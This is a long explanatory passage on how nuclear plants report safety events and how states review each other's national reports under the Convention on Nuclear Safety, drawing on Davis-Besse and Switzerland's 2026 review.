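| One hour | The plant declares an emergency, or its staff deliberately depart from the licence conditions to protect the public |
| Four hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require; a protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly; the company plans a press release about a matter of health, safety or the environment |
| Eight hours | The plant finds serious degradation, an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
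| 60 days from discovery | Written report on most of the above, and on some events that needed no call |

The last row matters because the two rules cover slightly different events. If a plant discovers that it ran for a week with a backup pump out of service, which is longer than its operating limits allow, and the other pump was available throughout, it may not have to telephone anyone, but it still has to write up the event.

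The match with the IAEA's minimum list is close, and in places almost word for word. Both texts refer to the condition of the plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". The phrase is precise enough for a treaty annex but has caused difficulty in practice. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024) sets out new NRC guidance on this criterion and the related one on unanalysed conditions. Before writing it, the NRC studied the notifications that plants had submitted and those they had later retracted, and held a public meeting on the subject in August 2023. Operators who have eight hours to decide whether a crack counts as serious degradation will sometimes report it, then retract the report after engineers have done their calculations. Short deadlines therefore lead to some retractions, but that is probably better than having operators wait until they are certain.

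These figures may change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a further package, published in September 2026, that would change reactor licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version. The NRC has also proposed amending section 50.72 for certain non-emergency events. Anyone who needs the deadlines for practical use should check the current code.

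### One event from discovery to repair

Davis-Besse, a pressurised-water reactor in Ohio, is a well-documented case where the reporting rules worked but the learning programme did not. The cooling water in such a reactor contains boric acid, which does little to stainless steel but can eat away ordinary steel if the water leaks onto it.

In 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC issued a bulletin asking other plants about their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable ones inspected by the end of the year, but agreed to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle there found that leaking acid had dissolved a cavity through the thick structural steel of the vessel's lid. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick,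 was holding back the reactor's pressure at that spot.

Nothing had escaped, so the United States did not have to notify other countries of an accident. Under the domestic rules, however, this was clearly serious degradation of a principal safety barrier, and the company reported it. The NRC sent a special inspection team and, on 18 March, issued a bulletin requiring every operator of a pressurised-water reactor in the country to report on the condition of its reactor's lid. In SSG-50's terms, this was an extent-of-condition check of the whole national fleet, ordered less than two weeks after the discovery. Because the NRC publishes its bulletins, foreign regulators could act on this one without waiting for an IRS report.

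The investigation then turned from the metal to the organisation. The company's analysis found that the leak had gone on for years and that managers had put production ahead of safety. From about 1999, there had been visible warning signs: rust-coloured deposits clogged the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor, and boric acid fouled the air coolers. Staff changed the filters more often and cleaned the coolers. Each job made sense by itself, but nobody drew the right conclusion from the pattern, which is the failure that trending is supposed to prevent. French engineers had found similar leaking nozzles as early as 1991, so foreign experience was also available.

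The company replaced the lid with one from an unfinished plant in Michigan and reformed its management, and the NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2004. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. By then its own task force had concluded that the NRC, the company and the industry had all failed to adequately review and follow up relevant operating experience. The United States had detailed reporting rules, a well-staffed regulator and more operating experience than any other country, yet nobody noticed the hole in the reactor lid until a repair crew found it by chance. A foreign delegation reading about the American system in a national report would have been very unlikely to notice the problem.

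### Regulators' own experience

The task force was unusual in that the regulator investigated itself. A newer IAEA text, *Regulatory Experience Feedback Management* (working number DS547), would make this routine. It is a draft safety guide on how regulators should learn from their own work. The January 2026 version had reached step 12 of the IAEA's drafting process, at which the Commission on Safety Standards, the senior body overseeing the standards, considers a draft for endorsement. Even when finished, the guide would contain only "should" recommendations, not requirements.

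DS547 builds on the guidance on regulatory experience, the half of Requirement 15 that SSG-50 treats briefly. Analysts study operating experience at the plant to find the root cause of an event, and regulatory experience to assess how well the regulator carried out licensing, inspection, enforcement and its other functions. One event can produce both. At Davis-Besse, the corroded lid was operating experience, while the inspectors' failure to grasp what the clogged filters meant, though they knew about them, was regulatory experience.

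The recommended process resembles the one for plants. Staff identify "findings", a term that covers good practices as well as failures. The regulator screens them against written criteria and records why it kept or dropped each one. Qualified staff analyse those it keeps and draw up an action plan. Senior management approves the plan after weighing costs and benefits, giving safety the highest priority. The regulator then carries out the plan, checks its effect and shares the lessons with others, including regulators abroad.

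The draft describes several ways this can fail. Staff may fear the consequences of criticising their own office, or lose interest because the work is added to their other duties. Departments may keep what they know to themselves. Some people may use the system to pursue personal grievances, particularly if they have no other outlet for them. DS547 recommends a "no-blame" working environment, with the usual exception for deliberate violations and gross negligence, and warns against making the process so bureaucratic that its burdens outweigh its benefits. It says less about a regulator whose leaders do not want to hear the findings. Senior managers approve the action plan, so they can also weaken it, and the main safeguard in the draft is that the reasons for their decision should be recorded.

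The draft also lists possible sources of lessons outside the regulator. The international ones include the IRS, peer review missions, the review meetings held under conventions, and the national reports that states submit to them. On that view, a regulator should read another country's national report partly to learn how it could improve its own work.

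## How a national report is examined

The parties read and question each other's national reports on a fixed timetable, then meet in Vienna to agree written findings on each country. They wrote the rules themselves. They have revised the main text, the process guidelines, nine times since 1999, according to the version list in the IAEA's *Guidelines Regarding the Review Process Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The current version dates from March 2025, and its Chinese edition is the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025).

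### One cycle, with dates

A cycle opens with an organisational meeting, where the parties divide into groups and elect people to run them. Each deadline falls a set time before the start of the review meeting. In the table, dates marked "about" are calculated from the intervals in the guidelines. The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety recorded the other dates for the tenth cycle.

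| Step | Time before the review meeting | Tenth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational meeting | About 19 months | 5 September 2024 |
| National reports due | Seven and a half months | 1 September 2025 |
| Written questions due | Four months | 15 December 2025 |
| Analysis of the questions | Two months | About 13 February 2026 |
| Officers meet to agree their approach | At least six weeks | About 1 March 2026 |
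| Written answers due | One month | 16 March 2026 |
| Draft findings on each country | Two weeks | About 30 March 2026 |
| Review meeting | | 13 to 24 April 2026 |

The parties therefore had 15 weeks to read the reports and write their questions. A group considers a question sent after the deadline only if both the country concerned and the group's chair agree. A party that submits its report late gives the others less time to question it, and one that submits after the question deadline may avoid written questions.

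A report can be submitted on time and still arrive after the general deadline for questions. Mongolia joined the Convention after the organisational meeting, so its report was due only 90 days before the review meeting. It submitted the report on 31 December 2025, on time but two weeks after the general deadline for questions. Uzbekistan, which also joined late, missed the 90-day deadline and submitted its report six weeks before the meeting.

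### What a state writes about events

Each party may choose the form and length of its national report, but similar reports are easier to compare. The parties' reporting guidelines, which the IAEA published in March 2025, therefore suggest an article-by-article account of about 150 pages for a country with nuclear plants. Under each item, the state should summarise how it meets the obligation, describe the national rules, explain what the regulator and the licence holders each do to apply them, and give the results. It should also say what has changed since the last report. The guidelines ask states to distinguish clearly between what their rules require and how far they have implemented them.

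Information about events belongs in three parts of the national report. The chapter on Article 19 covers the reporting rules, the statistics and the learning programmes. The opening summary should cover the lessons and corrective actions that followed significant events. The chapter on Article 6, which deals with existing plants, typically gives an overview of significant safety issues, including events from the past three years, and the response to them. A reviewer who wants to know how a country's system handled a particular event may have to combine information from all three.

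The guidelines favour aggregated data and overall trends, with particular issues at individual plants covered "where appropriate". A state can therefore follow them without describing any one event in much detail.

The industry sometimes helps write the national report. For example, the NRC, the American regulator, produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

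### How the parties form Country Groups

The parties examine national reports in Country Groups because 98 delegations could not discuss every report together in two weeks. In each group, a limited number of parties go through each member's entire report. The parties chose this arrangement at the first review meeting, in 1999, over subject groups, each of which would have included a delegate from every party. A single subject group would then have compared event reporting across all countries.

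This arrangement requires fewer experts from each country and helps reviewers see how the parts of a national system fit together. But no group is assigned to compare every country's event reporting rules, so a weakness that many countries share could be hard to notice when seven groups discuss it separately.

For the 2026 meeting, the parties used a new method to form the groups. The IAEA secretariat first sorts the parties into four categories, subject to the parties' approval:

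- countries with large nuclear programmes;
- countries with small programmes, including those building their first plant;
- countries without plants that plan to build them, or that voluntarily report on other civil reactors;
- countries without plants or plans that choose to submit only the minimum report, on emergency preparedness.

A random draw then fills the groups one place at a time, beginning with countries with large programmes. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors end up in the same group, the draw starts again. Each group should have at least four members with operating plants. The membership changes from one meeting to the next, so countries learn about different national systems and face different reviewers.

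The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026) lists the 14 members of Group 5 as China, the United States, South Africa, Switzerland, Mexico, Estonia, Qatar, Jordan, Niger, Syria, Madagascar, Sri Lanka, Portugal and Liberia. Most of them have never run a nuclear power plant. Delegates from those countries can still ask good questions about emergency planning or the regulator's independence, but they are less likely to have handled event reports from a plant themselves.

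Each group has four officers. The chair runs the sessions, the vice-chair stands in when necessary, the coordinator analyses the written questions, and the rapporteur drafts the findings. Rule 11 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) bars all four from serving in their own country's group, so no rapporteur drafts the findings on their own government.

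Under the process guidelines, the rapporteur and vice-chair should also have no personal or national interest in any of the group's countries. This is broader than a restriction on nationality and could exclude an official whose country is trying to sell a reactor to one of the members. The rapporteur must also edit the findings on screen while the group is talking and be willing to work overtime.

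### Written questions and the first draft

Any party may submit written questions on any national report, including those from outside its own group, by posting them on a restricted website that all the parties can read. The guidelines encourage each party to complete a template on the other members of its group, giving its overall opinion of each report, an assessment of progress since the last meeting and any findings it wants to propose.

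Some regulators publish the questions their country received, along with the answers. The Slovak regulator, UJD SR, did so in *Answers to Questions on National Report of the Slovak Republic* (2026), and the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, in *Answers to the Questions posted to Lithuania* (2026). Both documents identify the article of the Convention that each question concerns, but not the country that asked it.

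One reviewer asked Slovakia how information would get from a plant to the regulator if a blackout or flood disabled several communication links at once. The regulator replied that its emergency centre has a satellite link to the licence holder's centres, and that it keeps a secure fax for notifying the IAEA and the European Commission. It also said that the telephone exchange at the Bohunice plant can run on batteries for 10 hours, and volunteered that the plant's pagers can only receive messages, so the sender cannot tell whether a message has arrived. The answer is detailed enough for another regulator to compare with its own arrangements.

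Slovakia was also asked how it shows in practice that safety comes before production. It replied, in part, that the cause of every event is analysed, and that the regulator, UJD SR, requires corrective measures if production pressure or poor communication contributed and tracks how many events human error has caused. Reviewers have to take such an answer largely on trust.

The coordinator sorts each country's questions by subject, looks for common themes and sends the analysis to that country for clarification before circulating it. The rapporteur uses the questions, the analysis and any proposed findings to write a draft Country Review Report. All parties may comment on the draft. It should be on the restricted website two weeks before the meeting, so a delegation can read most of the criticism it will face and discuss it with its government before arriving.

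### In the session

The Country Groups met on five days in April 2026. A group with 14 members had to review almost three countries a day, although some countries did not attend and those without nuclear plants usually have less to discuss.

The regulator of the country under review leads its delegation, which may include plant operators. The regulator opens with a short presentation on changes to the nuclear programme, action on earlier Challenges, current Challenges and significant events since the last meeting. It then responds to the substantive written questions, and the discussion begins.

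Members of a group may speak about any report before that group. A party from another group may take part in the whole discussion of a report if it submitted a substantive written question or comment on that report before the deadline. All other parties may attend only as observers. A regulator that becomes interested in a neighbour's event reporting after the deadline can therefore only observe, unless the two countries are in the same group.

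The group then goes through the rapporteur's draft and changes it where necessary. It should finish the Country Review Report by the end of its discussion of that country, and the final version replaces the draft on the restricted website. At the closing plenary session, the rapporteur summarises the findings on each country. The country may respond, and any other party may comment.

### The four kinds of finding

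Country Groups record two kinds of finding about problems and two kinds of praise. The definitions in the table paraphrase the glossary in the Convention on Nuclear Safety report on Switzerland. The examples all concern event reporting in the same imaginary country with three reactors.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue for the country, which may require a demanding effort beyond its daily work, or a weakness it needs to remedy | Most of the regulator's event analysts will retire within five years |
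| Suggestion | An action needed to improve how the country carries out its obligations under the Convention | The regulator should set a deadline for full written event reports, because national rules contain none |
| Area of Good Performance | A commendable practice that the country has put into effect and that is a significant accomplishment for it, even if others already do the same | The plants have built a shared database of minor events, as plants in several other countries did earlier |
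| Good Practice | A new or revised practice that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, is not yet widespread and would suit similar programmes elsewhere | The regulator has a proven method, which few others use, for finding unreported events in maintenance records |

Challenges and Suggestions overlap, since a weakness that needs a remedy also calls for action. The main difference is that a Suggestion refers to the country's obligations under the Convention, while a Challenge can describe a country that meets all these obligations but faces a difficult decade. A Suggestion therefore sounds more like a criticism, which may be why the groups recorded nearly three times as many Challenges as Suggestions in 2026.

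Whether a praised measure counts as a Good Practice or an Area of Good Performance depends on how new it is. A shared database would have been a Good Practice when the first country built one, but becomes an Area of Good Performance once many others have built their own. Only a Good Practice must, by definition, be something other countries could usefully copy.

### Whether a country can block a finding about itself

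All four kinds of finding require the group's consensus, which normally means that no member formally objects. The process guidelines do not state explicitly whether the country under review is part of that consensus, but the rules taken together indicate that it is.

Rule 17 gives every participating party a representative in its own Country Group and assigns the group to review the parties "within that Group". Under the IAEA process guidelines, all members of the group are full participants, and only full participants give final agreement to a Country Review Report. The guidelines make no exception for the country under review. Rule 35 requires consensus on matters of substance. The Swiss report is consistent with these provisions, since it lists Switzerland as a member of the group that agreed the text by consensus.

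A country can therefore refuse a finding about itself, so outsiders should read a Challenge as a problem that the country was willing to see in writing. According to the guidelines, the country has often already identified the Challenge itself. The process is much better suited to problems that a regulator already admits and wants help with, such as a shortage of staff, than to problems that the government denies.

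The absence of a finding is also hard to interpret. If a report contains no Suggestions, perhaps nobody proposed one, or perhaps somebody did and the country objected. A delegation might also accept softer wording, or a Challenge in place of a Suggestion, and the final text would not show the compromise.

A country can use its veto to keep a finding out of the Country Review Report, but it cannot stop other delegations from raising the criticism in the session or at the closing plenary. Requiring the country's agreement also has some benefit, because a government that has accepted a Challenge cannot easily claim three years later that the reviewers misunderstood its situation.

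### How findings return

The next national report should respond to every Challenge and Suggestion in the country's last Country Review Report. Under the IAEA reporting guidelines, it should also cover any action the country volunteered at the meeting to take. Other parties can comment in writing on the progress. The delegation addresses earlier Challenges in its presentation, and the new Country Review Report records the group's conclusion on each one.

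The group can close a finding if it is satisfied and there is agreement on the text, so a country cannot declare its own problem solved. But if the country has done nothing, the group's main option is to record that the finding remains open and ask about it again at the next meeting.

### What changed after 2023

The Contracting Parties held their third extraordinary meeting in 2024. They trace four changes to it: the new method of forming groups, shorter Country Group sessions, checklists for identifying Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance, and a working group to edit the rules and guidelines. The shorter sessions generally finished on time in 2026. The checklists were less successful, and the parties found that the groups were still using different methods and reaching different results.

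The previous process guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), differ from the current ones in other ways, though the extraordinary meeting may not have caused every difference. Under the 2023 version, the rapporteur sought comments on the draft findings from the group's members, including the country concerned, whereas all parties can now comment. The officers also used to agree on a template for Country Review Reports before each meeting. An annex now sets out the recommended contents.

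A less obvious change concerns disagreement. The 2023 text said that a Country Review Report must give a balanced summary of the views expressed, and that it should include points of agreement and disagreement and highlight any areas of concern. The corresponding passage in the current text omits this, and the list of recommended contents does not mention disagreements. The rapporteur should still cover them when presenting the findings to the closing plenary, but together with the consensus rule, the change makes it more likely that a disputed criticism will be left out of the Country Review Report.

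The rules on speaking, the deadlines and the ban on officers serving in their own country's group are the same in both versions.

### Switzerland's report on events, and what the reviewers made of it

Switzerland has four operating reactors at three sites. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), wrote the national report, *Convention on Nuclear Safety 2025* (2025). The report's chapter on Article 19 is ten pages long.

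According to the chapter, a federal ordinance sets the time limits for reporting events to the regulator, and an ENSI guideline defines which events plants must report. The licence holder proposes a rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0, for no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. ENSI then decides the final rating. Plants must report events of public interest immediately, even those with no bearing on safety, and any event for which a plant issues a press release counts as one of public interest. Shift supervisors must show that they can classify events before they receive or renew their licences.

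According to the chapter, the Gösgen and Leibstadt plants each reported between 4 and 13 events a year from 2015 to 2024, averaging between 8 and 9. Swiss plants have had 19 level 1 events and two level 2 events since 1992. Most of the recent reports therefore concerned level 0 events, which fits ENSI's claim that its reporting threshold is low. The figures do not establish that the plants reported everything they should have.

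The chapter describes how Swiss plants learn from events. Managers discuss minor faults and near misses at daily meetings, and monthly reports to ENSI cover the foreign events that each plant has studied in detail. The chapter lists seven Swiss events that Switzerland shared through the IRS, including excessive radiation doses to workers and wrongly installed shock absorbers on emergency diesel generators. Switzerland also acted on foreign events. After a 1992 incident at Barsebäck in Sweden, in which debris clogged the strainers that protect emergency cooling pumps, Switzerland's two boiling-water reactors had larger strainers by the following year. The corrosion found at Davis-Besse led to no further action, because Switzerland had seen a small case of it in the early 1970s and had already tightened its inspection requirements. The chapter ends with a one-sentence statement that Switzerland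 complies with Article 19.

A careful reviewer would still have questioned some gaps in the chapter. It omits the time limits for reporting, so it offers no direct way to judge whether reports are "timely". It also omits how often ENSI's inspectors discover an event that a plant should have reported. The most recent foreign event on its list of lessons is Fukushima, in 2011, although the IRS has received hundreds of reports since then.

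Switzerland received 101 written questions and answered them all on time. The Country Review Report gives the number but not the questions, so it does not show whether any concerned event reporting. Eight of the 14 members of Group 5 submitted no written questions to any country during the cycle, so at most five other members of the group sent questions to Switzerland, and the rest came from parties in other groups.

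At its presentation in Vienna, ENSI described how it had dealt with significant events since the last meeting. The group noted this but recorded no positive or negative finding on event reporting. It identified four Areas of Good Performance: voluntarily taking part in a European review of fire protection, dismantling the Mühleberg plant without delay, developing rules for low-hazard facilities, and keeping analyses of natural hazards up to date. It identified no Good Practices or Suggestions.

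The only Challenge concerned staffing. At the previous meeting, Switzerland had received a Challenge about a shortage of qualified people, which it linked to the ban on new nuclear plants and the demand for workers in decommissioning. ENSI has since added the equivalent of 20 full-time employees. A national study found little risk of losing expertise over the next five to ten years, but suggested national strategies for the longer term. The group closed the old Challenge and recorded a new one, to establish "an overarching national competence strategy".

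The new Challenge is narrower and easier to check, because anyone at the next meeting can ask whether the strategy exists. It also came largely from the Swiss, whose government and industry had already identified the need for it. The study followed a 2021 visit by the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a team of foreign experts who examine a country's regulatory system on site. The Convention's reviewers were therefore not solely responsible for the progress. The team made seven recommendations and 13 suggestions, compared with the Country Group's one Challenge.

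ENSI's director general saw the outcome as evidence that Switzerland still has a high level of safety by international comparison, according to ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026). The Country Review Report, however, does not compare Switzerland with other countries. Its formal conclusions on compliance are that Switzerland submitted its report on time, attended the meeting, gave its presentation and answered questions. It does not confirm the Swiss statement about Article 19.

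The next review meeting runs from 9 to 20 April 2029. If the usual interval applies, Switzerland will have to report on its staffing strategy by late August 2028.

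## How peer pressure is meant to work, and who can see it

If Switzerland arrives at the 2029 meeting without the staffing strategy it agreed to establish, the other parties can only record the fact and ask about it again.

*The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) traces this kind of review to science and medicine, where peers judge each other's work. The prospect of their scorn, together with public scrutiny, discourages careless work. A researcher who presents bad data may lose promotions, grants and honours. The comparison with states is loose, because a country that submits a poor national report loses nothing comparable. The other parties have to influence it in less direct ways, each of which can succeed or fail independently of the others.

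### Writing the report

Peer pressure can first take effect while a country is writing its national report, before foreign experts read it. Under the IAEA process guidelines, each party is expected to write the report as a self-assessment that concentrates on open Challenges and on what the country has done since the last meeting. To write the chapter on Article 19, somebody at the regulator should find out how long plants take to report events, and may discover that nobody has been keeping track. Because foreign experts will read the chapter, the regulator has a reason to fix the problem before the report is due.

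This works only if a report's writers can obtain unflattering evidence and someone with the power to change things reads the report. An official who only updates the dates in the previous report learns nothing. Washington warned that some countries might lack the capacity to evaluate themselves, and suggested a fund or a team of staff to help them. The work is expensive even for a country with plenty of experts. She cited a preliminary American estimate that preparing for the first review meeting could cost the United States, which then had 109 reactors, as much as $1.1 million.

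Good evidence of this effect would be internal papers showing that drafting the report exposed a gap in a rule, which the regulator then changed while still drafting. Outsiders will rarely see such papers, and the finished report may describe only the improved rule. They can therefore easily miss the effect, and have little way to check a regulator's claim that it occurred.

### Answering experts in writing

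When a foreign expert asks about a specific gap, the regulator has to supply the missing fact, admit that it doesn't have it, or evade the question in view of every other party. The pressure depends on enough countries having people with the time and knowledge to ask. The Contracting Parties recorded that 33 of them asked no written questions in the 2026 cycle. Countries did better at answering. Of the 5,481 questions they received, they answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered.

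Those figures measure only punctuality, and reviewers have no right to visit a plant to check whether an answer is accurate. The United States proposed that small groups of reviewers visit some countries before each meeting and report their findings, but the review process still includes no such visits.

A question has affected safety if it leads to a change the country had not already planned. For example, if Slovakia's next national report said that Bohunice had bought two-way pagers because of the reviewer's question, that would be good evidence of an effect. Slovakia's candid answer about the present pagers shows only that the question drew out information.

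### Comparison with other countries

Suppose a regulator gives its plants 60 days to submit a full event report and learns that most comparable countries allow 30. It then has to decide whether the difference is justified. It is more likely to take the matter seriously if it respects those countries. A government can dismiss criticism as politics much more easily when it comes from a rival than when it comes from a close partner that runs the same type of reactor.

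Comparison also requires comparable information, which the parties may not provide because they are free to choose the form of their reports. Günther Handl, a professor of international law at Tulane University, argues in a 2003 article in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72* that the parties need standard formats and a manageable set of criteria. He cites a proposal by Carlton Stoiber, an American nuclear official, to track a few indicators, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, the share of time plants are available to run, and events reported on the INES scale.

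A ranking by number of reported events would be a poor way to compare reporting, because it would reward plants for not reporting events. It would be safer to compare the reporting rules and how often inspectors find unreported events.

Handl argued that if reviewers keep asking why a country departs from the IAEA standards, the standards will eventually bind states in practice, whatever their legal status. A country that adopted a stricter deadline after a meeting, and credited the country it copied, would be a small example of this. Similar rules in many countries would be weaker evidence, since regulators also meet elsewhere and read the same IAEA guides.

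### Findings that come back

The officials who accept a Challenge know that they or their successors will have to account for it in three years. This influences them only if the Challenge is specific enough to check, the next Country Group does check it, and the country would find it embarrassing to explain inaction.

Washington and Handl disagree about what sort of group would exert effective peer pressure. Washington drew on a study of the American nuclear industry, which found that peers' expectations have the most influence in small groups whose members stay together for a long time. She wanted states to appoint their representatives for extended periods and hold the discussions in more intimate settings. Handl preferred to change the membership periodically, because a settled group may develop a solidarity that undermines the review. The parties chose to change the membership, and in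 2026 most groups had about 14 members, so the review process loses much of the pressure that comes from familiarity. New reviewers can read what earlier ones asked for, which makes up for some of this loss.

Changing the groups does not remove the temptation to be lenient. Washington warned that reviewers may sympathise too much with a colleague's difficulties, or hope for gentle treatment when they are reviewed themselves. They may also play down dangers in public to protect the reputation of nuclear power. Handl quotes the Austrian lawyer Winfried Lang, who thought real condemnations would remain rare as long as governments accepted only other governments as judges.

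The number of findings that groups close is a poor measure of success, because the country under review helps to word them and may favour those it already plans to act on. More convincing evidence would be a government taking an expensive measure after a finding when it had previously refused to.

### Support for a regulator at home

Much of a review meeting consists of regulators talking to other regulators, who often don't control their own budgets either. In 2026 the Contracting Parties agreed that stable funding was essential for regulators to keep qualified staff, preserve their independence and plan oversight over the long term.

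A regulator whose finance ministry has refused its request for more event analysts may therefore welcome a Challenge about staffing. It can go home and point out that other countries consider the shortage serious, and that Article 8 obliges the state to provide adequate resources. In this case, pressure from foreign governments helps the regulator argue with its own government, rather than pushing a reluctant regulator to act.

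The argument has to reach whoever decides the budget, and that person has to care about the country's standing abroad or its treaty obligations. If a budget document cited the finding and the ministry then approved posts it had previously refused, that would be good evidence that the argument had worked. A ministry could object, with some justification, that the regulator had helped to write the advice it was now presenting as independent.

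This kind of support does not help when the regulator itself is the problem. An agency that does not want to confront plant operators, as in Japan before the Fukushima accident, has no reason to seek foreign criticism to use at home.

### Who can see what

Each kind of pressure needs an audience, and the rules give different audiences access to different material.

| Material | Other parties | The public |
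|---|---|---|
| National report | On submission | Within 90 days after the meeting, unless the party objects; sooner if the party chooses |
| Written questions and answers | On the restricted website | Only if a country releases its own |
| Country Group debate | Any party may attend, though some only as observers | No access |
| Country Review Report | On the restricted website | Not published by default, though Switzerland's is available |
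| Summary report on the whole meeting | All parties adopt it by consensus | At the end of the meeting |

Article 27 makes the content of the debates confidential and sets no date for its release. It also requires the parties to keep confidential any information that another party identifies as protected, and to use it only for the purpose for which they received it. Under Article 24, the parties can admit only intergovernmental organisations as observers, which excludes environmental groups and other private organisations. Each invitation needs consensus, and the observers must agree in writing to the same confidentiality rules.

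Journalists may attend the opening session and the part of the closing session where the parties adopt the summary report. In 2026 the organisers also webcast both. But the reviews of individual countries take place between these sessions, so journalists do not see them.

Most national reports are also released too late for outsiders to influence the questions. In the last cycle, the general release was not due until about 23 July 2026, more than seven months after the deadline for questions. By the April meeting, only 12 parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website: Argentina, Belarus, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Some others had published theirs on national websites. A citizens' group in one of these countries could have studied the report and suggested questions to a friendly foreign regulator,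 but groups elsewhere might have had no report to study.

The summary report is the only document the parties must publish, and the IAEA guidelines said in 2023 that it would not name any party. In practice, the parties do name those that miss procedural duties. The 2026 summary lists Lebanon, which has no nuclear power plant, four times, for submitting no national report, asking no questions, answering none and not attending. It does not link any of its safety findings to a named country. A country that skips the process therefore gets more public criticism than one that takes part and reveals a serious weakness.

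Readers can sometimes identify a party that the summary leaves unnamed. For example, the summary does not name the party that lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, but a footnote mentions disagreement over reporting on "ZNPP", the usual abbreviation for the Zaporizhzhya plant in Ukraine.

### Whether confidentiality buys candour

The usual defence of these rules resembles the one for keeping IRS reports restricted: people are more open in private. It has several steps, and some are stronger than others:

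1. A useful review needs information that a country could easily keep to itself.
2. Officials expect to suffer if that information becomes public.
3. They will therefore reveal more if the discussion is confidential.
4. The extra openness improves safety more than public scrutiny would have done.

The first step is sound, since reviewers cannot inspect plants. The second is plausible, but it doesn't apply to all information. A regulator that admits it has too few inspectors may face hostile headlines, questions in parliament and a lawsuit from opponents of a new reactor. American plants, however, keep reporting events even though the NRC publishes the notifications, because the law requires them to. Confidentiality matters more for information that countries aren't required to disclose, such as an official's doubts about whether a programme works.

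Defenders of the third step tend to overlook that confidentiality keeps the discussion from the press but not from the other 97 parties, which include rivals, neighbours who oppose nuclear power and countries that compete to sell reactors. An official who fears embarrassment abroad has reason to be careful in front of them too. The Contracting Parties described their discussions in 2026 as "lively and frank", but this was their own assessment, and outsiders cannot check it.

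Much of the disagreement is about the fourth step. If outsiders cannot see a finding, they cannot press a government to act on it. Washington thought peer review gets its force partly from public scrutiny. She argued that the parties must reach hard conclusions and "should not refrain from naming names". Handl objected that the secrecy might weaken both the review and public trust in it. He also pointed out that the consensus rule gives each party a veto over what the public learns.

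Defenders can reply that public criticism sometimes makes governments less cooperative. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that shaming is likely to provoke anger, resistance, denial or evasion, especially when outsiders appear to condemn local social practices. This applies only partly to nuclear safety, because criticising a late event report does not condemn a social practice, and the critics may live near the reactor. Publishing a technical finding is also much milder than a campaign to shame a country. Still, a government that has tied its prestige to a nuclear programme might well react defensively.

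Washington describes a similar problem with the IAEA's voluntary safety reviews of plants. Publishing poor results might push a plant to improve, but might also lead it to stop asking for reviews. The Convention requires national reports, so it is harder for a country to withdraw, but the country can still submit a less informative report.

Candour is a reasonable argument for keeping debates closed, since officials need to be able to think aloud. It is a weaker argument for withholding Country Review Reports, because the country concerned has already agreed to every word. The main objection to publishing them is that countries would bargain harder over the wording, so the reports might become blander. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. The parties could learn something about it by inviting volunteers to publish several reports in a row and checking whether the findings became vaguer,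 though the volunteers would probably be the countries with the least to hide.

### Management or enforcement

The argument over secrecy reflects an older dispute about why states comply with treaties. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out one position in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that states generally intend to comply with the treaties they join, and often fall short because the obligations are unclear or because they lack money and skills. They proposed managing compliance through discussion, analysis and persuasion. As Handl describes this model, repeated discussion gradually clarifies what the obligations mean.

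In 2000, Downs, Danish and Barsoom disputed a broader version of this idea, which holds that cooperation will deepen by itself if a treaty admits many states, requires little of them at first, plays down enforcement and leaves almost every decision to near-unanimity. The Convention has all four features. According to Handl, the three found that agreements designed this way had, on average, developed less cooperation than others.

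The finding is a serious warning, but it does not prove that the treaty's design caused the slow progress, because states may choose weak treaties for subjects they are least willing to cooperate on. A stronger draft might have attracted fewer members or never entered into force.

Managerialists take a high rate of compliance as a sign that persuasion works, but sceptics ask how much the treaty required, because states readily keep promises that require them to change little. On the sceptics' view, a government's record of punctual national reports is almost no evidence of whether it would close a profitable reactor because its peers thought the reactor unsafe.

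Both accounts fit parts of the Convention. Management can cure many faults in event reporting. A regulator may have no deadline for written reports because nobody thought to set one, or may have the data but no one trained to analyse trends. It gains little from leaving these things as they are, so advice and a reminder may be enough. Closing a dangerous plant is different, because the country may lose a large share of its electricity. Handl notes that Article 6 uses weak language on this point. It says that plans to close a plant "should" follow if upgrading proves impossible, and lets the state weigh the social and economic impact when it decides the timing. The Convention thus largely avoids demands that might need enforcement.

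Handl himself took a middle position. He found no sign that the review lacked an essential feature, but concluded that it still depended on each party's goodwill, cooperation and consent. He was writing after only two review meetings and left open whether the compromise would last.

### Evidence from other peer reviews

States also review each other in many other international organisations, so researchers can compare how much pressure different reviews exert. Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues presented an early version of one such comparison, *Fears of the Peers*, at a political science conference. The later article appeared in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict* (Maastricht University, FASoS Research, *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*). For it, Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen surveyed participants in five peer reviews and interviewed some of them about pressure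 from other states and from the public.

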